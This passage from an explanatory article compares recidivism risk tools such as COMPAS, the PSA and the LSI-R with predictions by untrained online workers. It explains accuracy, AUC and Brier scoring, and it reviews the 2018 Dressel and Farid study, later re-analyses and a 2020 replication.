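# Lay Judgment and Algorithmic Risk Scores in Experiments on Predicting Recidivism

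## Risk scores, reoffending data and how predictions are graded

A recidivism risk score is a number or category that expresses how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. A statistical tool calculates it from facts such as age and criminal record, and judges, probation officers and parole boards, especially in the United States, consider it along with the rest of the file. Since 2018, researchers have run experiments that compare these scores with predictions by people with no legal training, and others that show such people a score and record how they use it. The experiments address how useful a decision aid is when it is only slightly more accurate than the person it advises. Much of the disagreement over this question stems from differences in what counts as reoffending in the records and in which measure of success researchers choose.

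### Where the scores come in, and what goes into them

Officials can consult risk scores at several stages of a criminal case, but they make the decisions themselves. At the first stage, bail, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail, and on what conditions. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) point out in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that US jails take in more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and that the judge usually has a few minutes for each. About two thirds of the counties in a national survey used a pretrial tool, according to Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*. At sentencing, a score can influence the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the term, and restrictions such as electronic tagging. Parole boards and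 probation officers later use scores to help decide whether to release someone and how closely to supervise them.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool and the simplest of the three instruments relevant here. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for the courts that use it, lists nine factors: age at arrest, a violent current charge, a charge already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different subsets of these factors predict failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A clerk could do the scoring by hand. In NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a table from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, being under 23 adds two points to the new-arrest score, a pending charge adds three and one missed hearing in the past two years adds one. A 21-year-old with a pending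 charge, one recent missed hearing and no convictions has six points for new arrest. The same person has three points for failure to appear, because each outcome has its own weights. The tool converts these two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and reduces the violence total to a yes-or-no flag. Each court system writes its own table linking scores to conditions of release.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) requires an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Vose, Cullen and Smith, in *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, describe 54 questions in ten domains. Criminal history has ten questions, education and employment together have ten, and alcohol and drug problems have nine. The other seven domains are companions, attitudes, family, money, housing, leisure and emotional state. A trained practitioner adds a point for every item that counts against the person. A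 total of 0 to 13 is low risk and 41 to 54 is high, with three bands in between. Most of the items describe things that can change, since the inventory is also meant to guide treatment.

COMPAS, the benchmark in the 2018 comparison with laypeople, is a commercial product of Northpointe, now trading as equivant. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a profile for practitioners, says the full assessment has 137 items and takes an hour, including an interview. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company's reply to the 2018 study, says that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the remaining items measure a person's needs. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the components of the general recidivism scale as criminal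 involvement, vocational and educational problems, and drug problems, each covering several questions. The company has not published the exact formula, but Räz (2022) reports in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* that it has disclosed that the scale is a linear model, a weighted sum, which its developers fitted to data from 2002. The output is a decile from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile is a rank within a reference population, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

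All three tools use simple arithmetic by current standards. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one criminal-justice agency using a modern machine-learning model for this purpose, the Pennsylvania parole board. They suggest that the inputs may be too few and too simple for more complex methods to improve predictions much.

### What the records count as reoffending

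These tools predict contact with the authorities. The developers of COMPAS fitted its general scale to any arrest, for a misdemeanour or a felony, within two years of the assessment, according to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*. The PSA counts arrests only while a case is pending. Among the LSI studies that Vose and colleagues reviewed, the most common measure of reoffending was a return to prison or jail (27%), followed by rearrest (22%) and reconviction (20%). The base rate, the share of people in a dataset who reoffend, therefore depends on how reoffending is defined as well as on the people. It also depends on what is illegal. In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation, the US news organisation ProPublica counted arrests for driving with an expired licence as reoffending.

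Rearrest data miss crimes that nobody reports or that the police fail to solve, and they include people who did nothing. These errors matter more because they are not uniform. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), an analysis of violent crimes in the United States, found that the chance of an arrest varied substantially with the type of offence and the place. Adjusting for race is not a simple way to correct the errors either. For assault and robbery, the analysis found arrest rates generally higher for White offenders, although a common worry is that heavier policing of Black people inflates their arrest counts. One hypothesis it offers is that police put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. When the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the crimes, the strength and even the direction of the link with race changed with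 the sample. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend pretrial tools, accept that bias in policing and charging affects any assessment that uses official records, including a judge's. For some groups, including sex offenders, a tool fitted to arrests could severely underestimate the risk of a new offence.

Reoffending data also have more mundane gaps. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found that 10 of the 16 larger independent studies they reviewed had no outcome data for people who moved out of the state or region. Judges are also hard to grade, because no record shows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts observe directly. The experiments with laypeople still mostly use rearrest, so a participant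 or tool that "predicts recidivism" well in them is predicting arrests well.

### Five ways to grade the same ten predictions

Suppose a tool gives ten invented defendants the following risks, and a researcher looks up the outcomes two years later.

| Defendant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
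| New arrest | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Four of the ten have a new arrest, so the base rate is 40%.

Classification accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. It requires a cut-off. With the cut-off at 50%, the tool predicts a new arrest for A, B, C and D. It is right about B and C, and it correctly predicts no new arrest for G, H, I and J. Six of its ten predictions are right, so its accuracy is 60%.

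The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flagged, which here is two of six (A and D), or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it missed, which here is two of four (E and F), or 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 25% would catch both E and F without flagging any more non-reoffenders. In real data, a lower cut-off normally means fewer missed reoffenders but more false alarms. Where to set it depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is, and that cannot be determined from data.

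The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Pairing each of the four reoffenders with each of the six non-reoffenders makes 24 pairs. B and C each outrank five non-reoffenders, all but A, while E and F each outrank four. The reoffender therefore ranks higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

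The Brier reward grades the probability itself. It is one minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 0 or 1. For B the gap is 0.2 and the reward 0.96. For A, at 90% with no arrest, the gap is 0.9 and the reward only 0.19. Averaged over all ten defendants it comes to 0.775. (Many papers report the squared gap itself, the Brier score, for which lower is better.)

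A forecaster who predicts no new arrest for anyone is also right six times in ten, matching the tool's accuracy without distinguishing between defendants. Giving all ten defendants a flat 40% yields a Brier reward of 0.76, barely below the tool's 0.775, with an AUC of 0.5. Brier rewards bunch together like this because answering 50% every time guarantees 0.75, so a gap of one or two hundredths between two forecasters can be a real difference in skill.

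Accuracy is a less useful measure when the outcome is rare. Violent rearrest before trial typically happens to fewer than 1% to 3% of those released, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin. If 20 of 1,000 people will have such an arrest, predicting that nobody will is 98% accurate but identifies none of the 20. A tool that caught 15 of them and wrongly flagged 100 other people would be more informative, yet only 89.5% accurate. Only 15 of its 115 flags would be correct, though, so a judge who read a flag as "dangerous" would mostly be wrong.

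AUC does not measure calibration, the match between stated risks and the rates that follow. Halving every probability in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the Brier reward drops to 0.754, below that of the flat forecast. Fazel and colleagues found that only two of 36 validation studies of sentencing tools reported calibration, both for the same sex-offence instrument. In one of those studies, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

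For most tools in use, the AUC is the only measure available. In independent studies with more than 500 people, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools, and from 0.58 to 0.69 for the LSI-R, which had the most evidence. Smaller studies, and studies in which a tool's developers took part, typically reported higher figures. For six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 from the 2021 review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues. The PSA did somewhat worse in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, in which Severson and Ferguson obtained AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 across its three outcomes in 22,387 New Mexico felony cases. The tools clearly beat chance, but not by a wide margin. Their AUCs can't show whether they also beat people unless people are graded on the same cases.

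### Broward County

The best-known dispute over grading concerns Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of people arrested there and matched them to later arrests. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that the score was right 61% of the time, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. (*Machine Bias* gives 61% as the share of flagged people who were later arrested, which is different from accuracy over everyone.) The errors were uneven. According to Räz's summary of the figures, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants who had no new arrest, and had missed 28% and 48% of those who did reoffend. Northpointe replied that a tool is fair if its flags are equally reliable for each group, and that COMPAS met this test. Demirchyan (2025),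 in *Algorithmic fairness*, explains that when base rates differ, as they did in Broward, an imperfect tool cannot equalise the reliability of its flags and both error rates at once, so no adjustment could have satisfied both sides. For example, if 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another, a tool might catch 60% of the reoffenders in each group, with 60% of its flags correct in each. In the first group it would flag 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, out of 50 who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second it would flag 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, out of 80 who did not reoffend, a rate of 10%.

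The Broward file became a standard test set, but it contains too many reoffenders because ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off date to people without a new arrest and not to those with one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a two-year base rate of 45.1% in the published file and 36.2% after a simple correction. The error barely changes the false positive rate or the tool's overall accuracy. However, it lowers the accuracy a forecaster has to beat, because predicting no new arrest for anyone would be right about 55% of the time in the published file and about 64% in the corrected one.

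### Formulas against experts

People have been comparing formulas with experts at predicting reoffending for about a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board and drew up 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added them up. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the results. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could answer "uncertain". When they expected a man to keep to his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they expected him to break it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's sum, which had no "uncertain" option, was right 86% of the time when it predicted that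 a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted that he would break it.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and a dozen or so similar studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. Later reviews support his conclusion, though they also found many near-ties. In the 136 comparisons that Grove and colleagues gathered in 2000, the formula was clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were within about five percentage points in 48%, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. In the 48 comparisons that Ægisdóttir and colleagues gathered in 2006, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%. Vose and colleagues cite the Grove review as showing formulas "consistently more accurate", but near-ties were as common in that review as clear wins for the formula.

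Recht's explanation is that the terms of the contest favour the formula almost by definition. Meehl's comparisons have a short list of possible outcomes, give both sides the same recorded facts, and judge them on their average score. Group together all the people with identical facts, and let q be the share of one such group who reoffend. A forecaster who states probability p for everybody in that group earns an average Brier reward of

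1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The middle term is a loss that nobody working from those facts can avoid. The last term is the loss the forecaster adds, and it is zero only when p equals q. The best possible prediction is therefore a rate, and statistics is a way of finding rates. If q is 40% and an expert predicts 60% for one person and 20% for another with the same facts, this inconsistency adds an average loss of 0.04. Other scoring rules have different formulas, but the best prediction still depends only on q and the rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of scoring rule determines the best method.

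Clinicians can object that they notice things the table leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl did not deny that experts spot such exceptions, but he answered that one can count how often they are right when they think they have spotted one, so their judgment can also be assessed statistically. Recht accepts the logic but doubts that everything should be treated this way, partly because the person before the court has a stake in the individual case, not in the average.

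The argument shows that the best rule is statistical, but not that any particular statistical rule, such as COMPAS, is good. As Recht says explicitly, a tool can have too few useful inputs, or rates that have become outdated since its developers collected the data. A model fitted to records from 2002 is an obvious candidate for outdated rates. Still, the comparisons Meehl and his successors collected were mostly between formulas and trained professionals, and the professionals rarely did clearly better. Few people would have expected amateurs to do well. In January 2018, however, a study reported that untrained online workers who read a few lines about each Broward defendant had predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

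## Untrained people against COMPAS: the 2018 study and its re-analyses

Julia Dressel did the research for her undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, with the computer scientist Hany Farid. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, also reported that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. They wrote that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". Other researchers have since re-analysed the same answers about the same defendants, and the study's narrower findings have held up much better than this broad conclusion.

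### Fifty defendants for a dollar

The researchers drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's Broward County file and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They hired 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Twenty workers judged each set, so every defendant received 20 predictions. Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues, who later repeated this procedure, describe it in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020).

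Each vignette was a short paragraph giving seven facts: the defendant's sex and age, the charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. It was followed by a line explaining the offence. In an invented example, the defendant is a 27-year-old man charged with grand theft, a felony, who has three adult convictions, one juvenile misdemeanour charge and no juvenile felony charges. The worker answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" The screen then showed whether the answer was right, along with the worker's accuracy so far.

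Workers earned $1 for the 50 vignettes and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time, almost the same as COMPAS's accuracy. The researchers used three trick questions to identify people who were not reading. One stated California's nickname and then asked whether California had a nickname. They excluded anyone who got any of these questions wrong.

The average worker was right about 62% of the time. Dressel and Farid also pooled the workers by majority vote, so that the crowd's prediction for a defendant was whatever most of the 20 had answered. The crowd was right about 67.0% of the 1,000 defendants and COMPAS about 65.2%. By Mallari and colleagues' count, 57% of the black defendants in the sample reoffended and 37% of the others, which makes about 48% overall. Predicting no new arrest for anyone would therefore have been right 52% of the time. (ProPublica's figure of 61% for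 COMPAS seems to be the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest, since its own error rates imply an overall accuracy of about 65%.)

### The average worker and the majority vote

Press reports often merged the claim that one untrained person matches COMPAS with the claim that a crowd does. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, for instance, gave accuracy rates of 63% for people and 65% for COMPAS and called the difference insignificant. COMPAS was more accurate than individuals, and Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the margin was statistically significant, although Dressel and Farid described the workers as "just barely" less accurate. The margin is about three more correct predictions per 100 defendants.

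The claim that the crowd matched COMPAS in accuracy is sound. The crowd predicted correctly for 18 more defendants in 1,000, a difference well within chance, and the two ranked defendants about equally well. Motherboard's *Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey* (2018) gives an AUC of 0.71 for the crowd and 0.70 for COMPAS.

Pooling helped less than one might expect. Suppose 21 people judge a defendant, each has a 62% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 11 of them are, and the chance of that is

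Σ (from k = 11 to 21) C(21, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(21 − k) ≈ 0.87,

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. Using 20 people and settling ties with a coin gives 86%. The real crowd of 20 reached only 67%. Three independent people would have done about as well, since 0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 is 0.68. So the workers must have tended to be wrong about the same defendants.

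This is to be expected when everyone reads the same seven facts. If 60% of a group of young men with identical long records reoffend, a sensible reader will predict that all of them will. Other sensible readers will make the same prediction and be wrong about the same 40%, so adding readers won't correct those errors.

Voting does remove inconsistency, which was common. In a later experiment, Mallari and colleagues showed workers the same profiles three times, changing only the race, and on average the answers agreed 75% of the time. Race may explain some of that variation, but most of it looks like noise, because race changed the overall rate of yes answers very little. In the 2018 data, voting mainly lowered the false positive rate, from 39.8% for individual workers to 32.3% for the majority. The false negative rate fell only from 35.4% to 33.8%.

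Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) takes this as a warning against relying on any single person. However, each worker judged only 50 defendants, so luck could affect their scores a lot. If all 400 workers had had the same 62% chance of being right each time, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about seven points, and the best and worst would probably have been in the low 80s and low 40s. The range is therefore weak evidence that some workers were much better than others.

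According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the crowd and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69.2% of the defendants. They made some different mistakes, so combining their predictions could be more accurate than using either alone.

### Age and earlier convictions

Dressel and Farid's other main result involved no human judgment. They fitted logistic regressions to the Broward data. With two inputs, such a model has the form

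log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age + c × convictions,

where p is the estimated chance of reoffending and the computer chooses a, b and c to fit past cases. To see how it works, take the invented values a = 1, b = −0.05 and c = 0.15, so that one more conviction raises the estimate as much as being three years younger. A 22-year-old with two convictions then has an estimated risk of 55%, and a 45-year-old with two convictions has 28%. The older person would need nine convictions to get above 50%.

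This two-input model was right 66% of the time, according to Motherboard. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives 66.6% for a version with all seven facts from the vignettes, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS on the whole Broward dataset. The other five facts hardly improved accuracy once the model had age and convictions. Bansak's models also relied most on those two, followed by the charge.

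equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected to the comparison on two grounds. One was the count of 137 inputs, since the risk score uses six. Dressel and Farid replied to Motherboard that the number made no difference, because two inputs were as accurate either way. They are right about accuracy, although "two against 137" did make the result sound more embarrassing than it was.

equivant also suspected overfitting: if the researchers had built and tested their model on the same people, its accuracy would look better than it was. This is a reasonable worry about complicated models, but a model with three adjustable numbers and thousands of cases has very little scope to overfit. Bansak tested a seven-input logistic regression only on defendants it had not been fitted to, and it was right 65% to 70% of the time. A better objection would have been that the new models learned from Broward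 County defendants and COMPAS did not. Some of their success may come from knowing local arrest rates, and a court elsewhere could not count on it without fitting the model again.

Dressel and Farid suggested that there may be a limit to how well anyone can predict a person's future from historical data. Bansak leaves open whether reoffending is inherently hard to predict or whether the records lack important variables. The COMPAS questionnaire covers education, work and drugs, which the vignettes left out, yet COMPAS predicted no better than a model using only age and convictions. This is slight evidence that the extra variables add little, but COMPAS weights the answers by a formula from 2002, and a newer model might get more out of the same information. The crowd, COMPAS and the simple models had similar scores, which suggests that the basic facts support an accuracy somewhere in the high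 60s for this sample, and that fairly simple methods can get close to it.

### Race, unstated and stated

The workers in the main experiment did not know any defendant's race, but their errors were still uneven by race, in the same direction as those of COMPAS. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the workers' figures below from the 2018 answers, counting each worker's predictions separately. The COMPAS figures are ProPublica's and cover the whole Broward file.

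| | False positives, black defendants | False positives, white defendants | False negatives, black defendants | False negatives, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers | 46.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 42.7% |
| COMPAS | 45% | 23% | 28% | 48% |

Pacific Standard reports that, among the 1,000 defendants in the study, the workers' pooled predictions and COMPAS both had a false positive rate close to 40% for black defendants.

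As in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, different rearrest rates can produce this pattern without anyone knowing or guessing a defendant's race. Workers who relied on the criminal record predicted reoffending more often for black defendants, including those who did not reoffend. Dressel and Farid acknowledged that unequal arrest rates complicate the comparison, noting that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Holsinger and colleagues object that Dressel and Farid used the error rates as a measure of bias anyway. The objection is fair, but COMPAS's error rates also differed between black and white defendants, however one interprets the gaps.

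In a second condition, Dressel and Farid gave a new group of workers the same vignettes with the defendant's race added. The crowd's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 67.0% without race, and its AUC was 0.71 in both conditions. Error rates still differed between black and white defendants. Dressel and Farid concluded that including race had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness.

Mallari and colleagues doubted that this finding would hold if race were more noticeable, since a single word in a paragraph is easy to miss. They first repeated the condition without race and got an average accuracy of 61.7%, close to the original. Then they showed the same 1,000 defendants to 1,600 workers in four versions: without race, with race stated in the text, with a photograph, and with both. They had no pictures of the real defendants, so they used faces from a research database, matched by age,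 race and sex.

Neither the word alone nor the photograph alone made a significant difference. Workers shown both predicted reoffending for 53.1% of defendants, compared with about 55% in the other versions. The change was significant only for black defendants, and it was in their favour. Their false positive rate fell from 48.6% to 44.7%, while their false negative rate rose from 28.3% to 30.0%. Accuracy stayed the same. Female workers accounted for nearly all of the effect, predicting reoffending for 54.0% of defendants with both cues and 56.6% with neither.

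A further experiment kept the facts constant and varied only the defendant's race. Each of 1,600 workers saw 20 profiles three times: as a black defendant, as a white defendant and with no race given. They predicted reoffending in 54.0% of the black versions, 55.0% of the white versions and 53.4% of the versions without race. Again, only women showed a significant difference between the black and white versions. The versions without race had the lowest rate, whereas in the previous experiment showing both cues had lowered predictions of reoffending. Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs humanise defendants and that this effect carried over to profiles without a photograph.

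These effects are small, and the evidence for the first is weaker than it appears. Its test statistic is about what one would get by treating all 80,000 answers as independent, although each worker gave 50 of them. The second experiment is more convincing because it compares each worker's answers about the same facts. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that online workers are harsher on black defendants than on others with the same record. However, participants may have realised that the researchers were interested in race and adjusted their answers, which would make the results a poor guide to how people judge when they are not being studied.

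### Votes are not probabilities

Courts usually receive a risk level rather than a yes-or-no prediction, so Bansak tested how good the crowd's predictions were as probabilities. He treated the share of the 20 workers who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of risk, so 15 yes answers meant a 75% risk. He compared these estimates with those from a logistic regression and from boosted trees, a more flexible method that adds up many small decision trees. Both models used the seven facts from the vignettes and were trained on other Broward defendants.

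The table gives the results for the 1,000 defendants in the original study, with Bansak's Brier scores converted to Brier rewards. The ranges for the models are 95% intervals from fitting them 1,000 times to resampled data.

| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of 20, race not stated | 67.0% | 0.709 | 0.760 |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 0.70 | not reported |
| Logistic regression | 67.2–69.4% | 0.735–0.742 | 0.789–0.791 |
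| Boosted trees | 67.2–69.7% | 0.730–0.748 | 0.790–0.797 |

The models did better on every measure, though only slightly on accuracy. When Bansak drew a new random set of 1,000 test defendants each time, the intervals widened enough to include the crowd's accuracy and AUC, and he calls the evidence on those two measures limited and perhaps inconclusive. The crowd's Brier reward was worse in both analyses, and the gap is larger than it looks because giving every defendant the sample's base rate of 48% would already earn about 0.751. The crowd improved on that by about 0.01, and the models by about 0.04.

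The crowd was overconfident, in that its vote shares were too often near 0% or 100%. This is partly because the workers were asked for a yes or no answer. If all 20 workers privately think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 answer yes and the vote share is 100%. The share measures how much the workers agree, which is related to risk but different from it. Bansak grants that Dressel and Farid never presented the shares as probabilities, and that there was no particular reason to expect them to work as such.

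Rescaling the vote shares, for example by reading a 100% vote as a 75% risk, could reduce the overconfidence. Bansak doubts this would be enough, because defendants with higher vote shares did not always reoffend more often than those with lower ones, though he notes that chance may explain some of the irregularity. The AUC is the fairer measure of how much the workers knew, since rescaling would not change it. By that measure, the models did modestly better than the crowd with the same seven facts, ordering about three more pairs correctly in every 100. The much larger gap in Brier rewards arose partly because people were asked for a yes or no.

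Bansak's comment defends statistical prediction in general, and he says it was not meant to support or refute the criticism of COMPAS. But his results, compared with COMPAS's figures, reflect no better on COMPAS than on the crowd. Two models that anyone could fit to public data ranked the defendants better than the commercial tool did.

### Whether the experiment favoured the workers

Holsinger and colleagues, eight researchers and practitioners who say they have no ties to COMPAS or its owner, wrote their rejoinder for a journal read by probation officers. Their main argument is that the workers had help that judges don't get.

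The vignettes helped participants partly because nearly everything in them is a known predictor of reoffending. A real case file might also cover housing, family, mental health, military service, money and a statement from the victim, much of it irrelevant to risk and some of it prejudicial. Earlier research had found that people predict violence more accurately when they have a checklist of relevant factors, and Holsinger and colleagues think the vignettes worked like one. Sharad Goel, a Stanford researcher who studies risk assessment, similarly said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that nonexperts can compete with algorithms when told to focus on the right things.

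This is a strong objection to treating the workers as stand-ins for judges. It also raises doubts about COMPAS, because if seven well-chosen facts are enough for a crowd of untrained people to match the tool's accuracy, much of its value may lie in the choice of facts, which a court can get from a short list.

The other help was feedback after every vignette on whether the worker had been right, whereas judges seldom find out how their decisions turned out. Holsinger and colleagues say that this feedback trained the workers, which is plausible. They also say that it probably "overfitted" the workers' predictions to the data, which is wrong because each worker answered before learning the outcome, so every answer was a prediction about a new case. They are right that a better test would train people first and then have them judge new defendants without feedback.

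In 2020 Dressel and Farid answered the feedback objection in *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* in Scientific American. They argued that the feedback made up for online workers' lack of experience, since these workers may know nothing about criminal justice, whereas judges, prosecutors and probation officers build up knowledge over years. But officials who make decisions for years do not necessarily learn the results.

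The evidence on how much feedback mattered is mixed. Mallari and colleagues removed feedback from their photograph experiment, raised the basic pay to $1.50, and still found an average accuracy of 62.5% in the version without race. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) closely reproduced the 2018 result under similar conditions but found a particularly large advantage for algorithms when people received no feedback.

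Two of the rejoinder's other complaints are speculative, because Holsinger and colleagues have no data on either. The task's title, "Predicting Crime", may have attracted people with relevant training, and nobody asked the workers about their backgrounds. The $5 bonus may also have led some to search online for the best predictors of reoffending. Mallari and colleagues expected the same 50 vignettes to take about ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. The predictors a quick search would have turned up (youth, a criminal record and being male) are also easy to guess.

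They also criticise Dressel and Farid for ignoring decades of research in which formulas outperformed human judgment, including Meehl's book and the later reviews. Dressel had told Motherboard that the most recent published comparison of algorithms and people at predicting recidivism that she and Farid could find was a Canadian one from 1984. This gap is odd given how prominent the reviews are, but the reviews cover many kinds of prediction by trained professionals and could not have shown how COMPAS compares with untrained people in Broward County.

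### What equal accuracy implies

equivant welcomed the finding of "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as further confirmation that COMPAS works, since its AUC met the 0.70 that the field increasingly accepts as the standard for a well-designed tool. Dressel and Farid replied that their workers had managed 0.71. Both are right about the numbers. COMPAS does meet the standard, and the standard is low enough for 20 strangers with a paragraph of information to meet it too.

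The two-input model is itself an algorithm, and it was about four percentage points more accurate than the average worker, who had more information. That is a good reason to reject the doubt about "the entire effort" of algorithmic prediction. The findings support a narrower criticism, that in Broward County a commercial product with an unpublished formula was no more accurate than a calculation anyone could do and check. A court could reasonably question whether such a product is worth paying for, but the findings give it no reason to prefer unaided judgment.

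Dressel also told Scientific American that tools with an accuracy of 65% to 70% are not good enough when a score can help keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. Even if such a score is a poor basis for jailing people, somebody has to make these decisions, so it still matters whether they would be better without it. On the Broward figures, an official who predicted as well as the average worker would make about three more correct predictions per 100 defendants by copying COMPAS every time, and about four more by copying the two-input model. Officials sometimes overrule the scores, so the actual gain depends on which ones they overrule.

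## Repeating the comparison with different feedback, information and base rates

Those gains of three or four correct predictions per 100 come from one experimental setting. About half the defendants reoffended, each vignette contained seven facts, and the workers learned the outcome after every answer. Officials seldom work under such conditions. In 2020, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied all three conditions. They got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid on the original cases, but the algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases.

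### Four sets of cases and a finer scale

The team again hired workers on Mechanical Turk, paid them $1 plus a bonus of up to $5, and used only the answers of those who passed two attention checks. In all, 645 workers made 32,250 predictions, 50 each.

| Cases | Number | What counted as reoffending | Base rate | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, any crime | 1,000 | New arrest | 48% | Short |
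| Broward County, violent crime | 1,000 | New violent arrest | 11% | Short |
| LSI-R, a midwestern state | 311 | New arrest | 29% | Short or enriched |
| LSI-R, a southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison or jail | 9% | Short or enriched |

The two Broward sets contain the same 1,000 defendants as the 2018 study and differ only in the outcome. The LSI-R sets contain people on probation or other supervision, with at least a year of follow-up.

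Participants stated a probability instead of answering yes or no. They first chose one of six bands, the lowest covering risks of 1% to 16% and the highest 84% to 99%, and then one of five values within the band. This 30-point scale has no 50% option, so the researchers could also read every answer as a yes or a no. The bonus depended on the Brier reward, which on average pays people most when they state the probability they believe.

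Within each set of cases, the researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. For the LSI-R cases, they also randomly assigned participants to read either short or enriched vignettes. The effect of the base rate is harder to isolate because the four sets were separate experiments, and the LSI-R sets differ from the Broward sets in many other ways. The two Broward experiments give the cleanest comparison of base rates.

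### Feedback on the original cases

Psychologists call a setting "kind" if people see the result of each judgment at once, and "wicked" if results arrive late or never. In kind settings, people are good at learning how likely an outcome is, even when nobody explains the rules. Lin and colleagues therefore suspected that the 2018 workers had learned from the feedback, and that people without it would do worse.

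To allow for this learning, the researchers used only the last ten answers to grade participants who received feedback. The fitted model in the table is a logistic regression that they trained on the other 6,214 Broward defendants, using the facts in the vignettes. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting that no one would be arrested again.

| Accuracy, Broward cases | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Fitted model | "No" for everyone |
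|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| New violent arrest | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback made very little difference to predictions of any new arrest. The two-point gap is based on 480 graded answers from 48 people with feedback, so it is well within what chance could produce.

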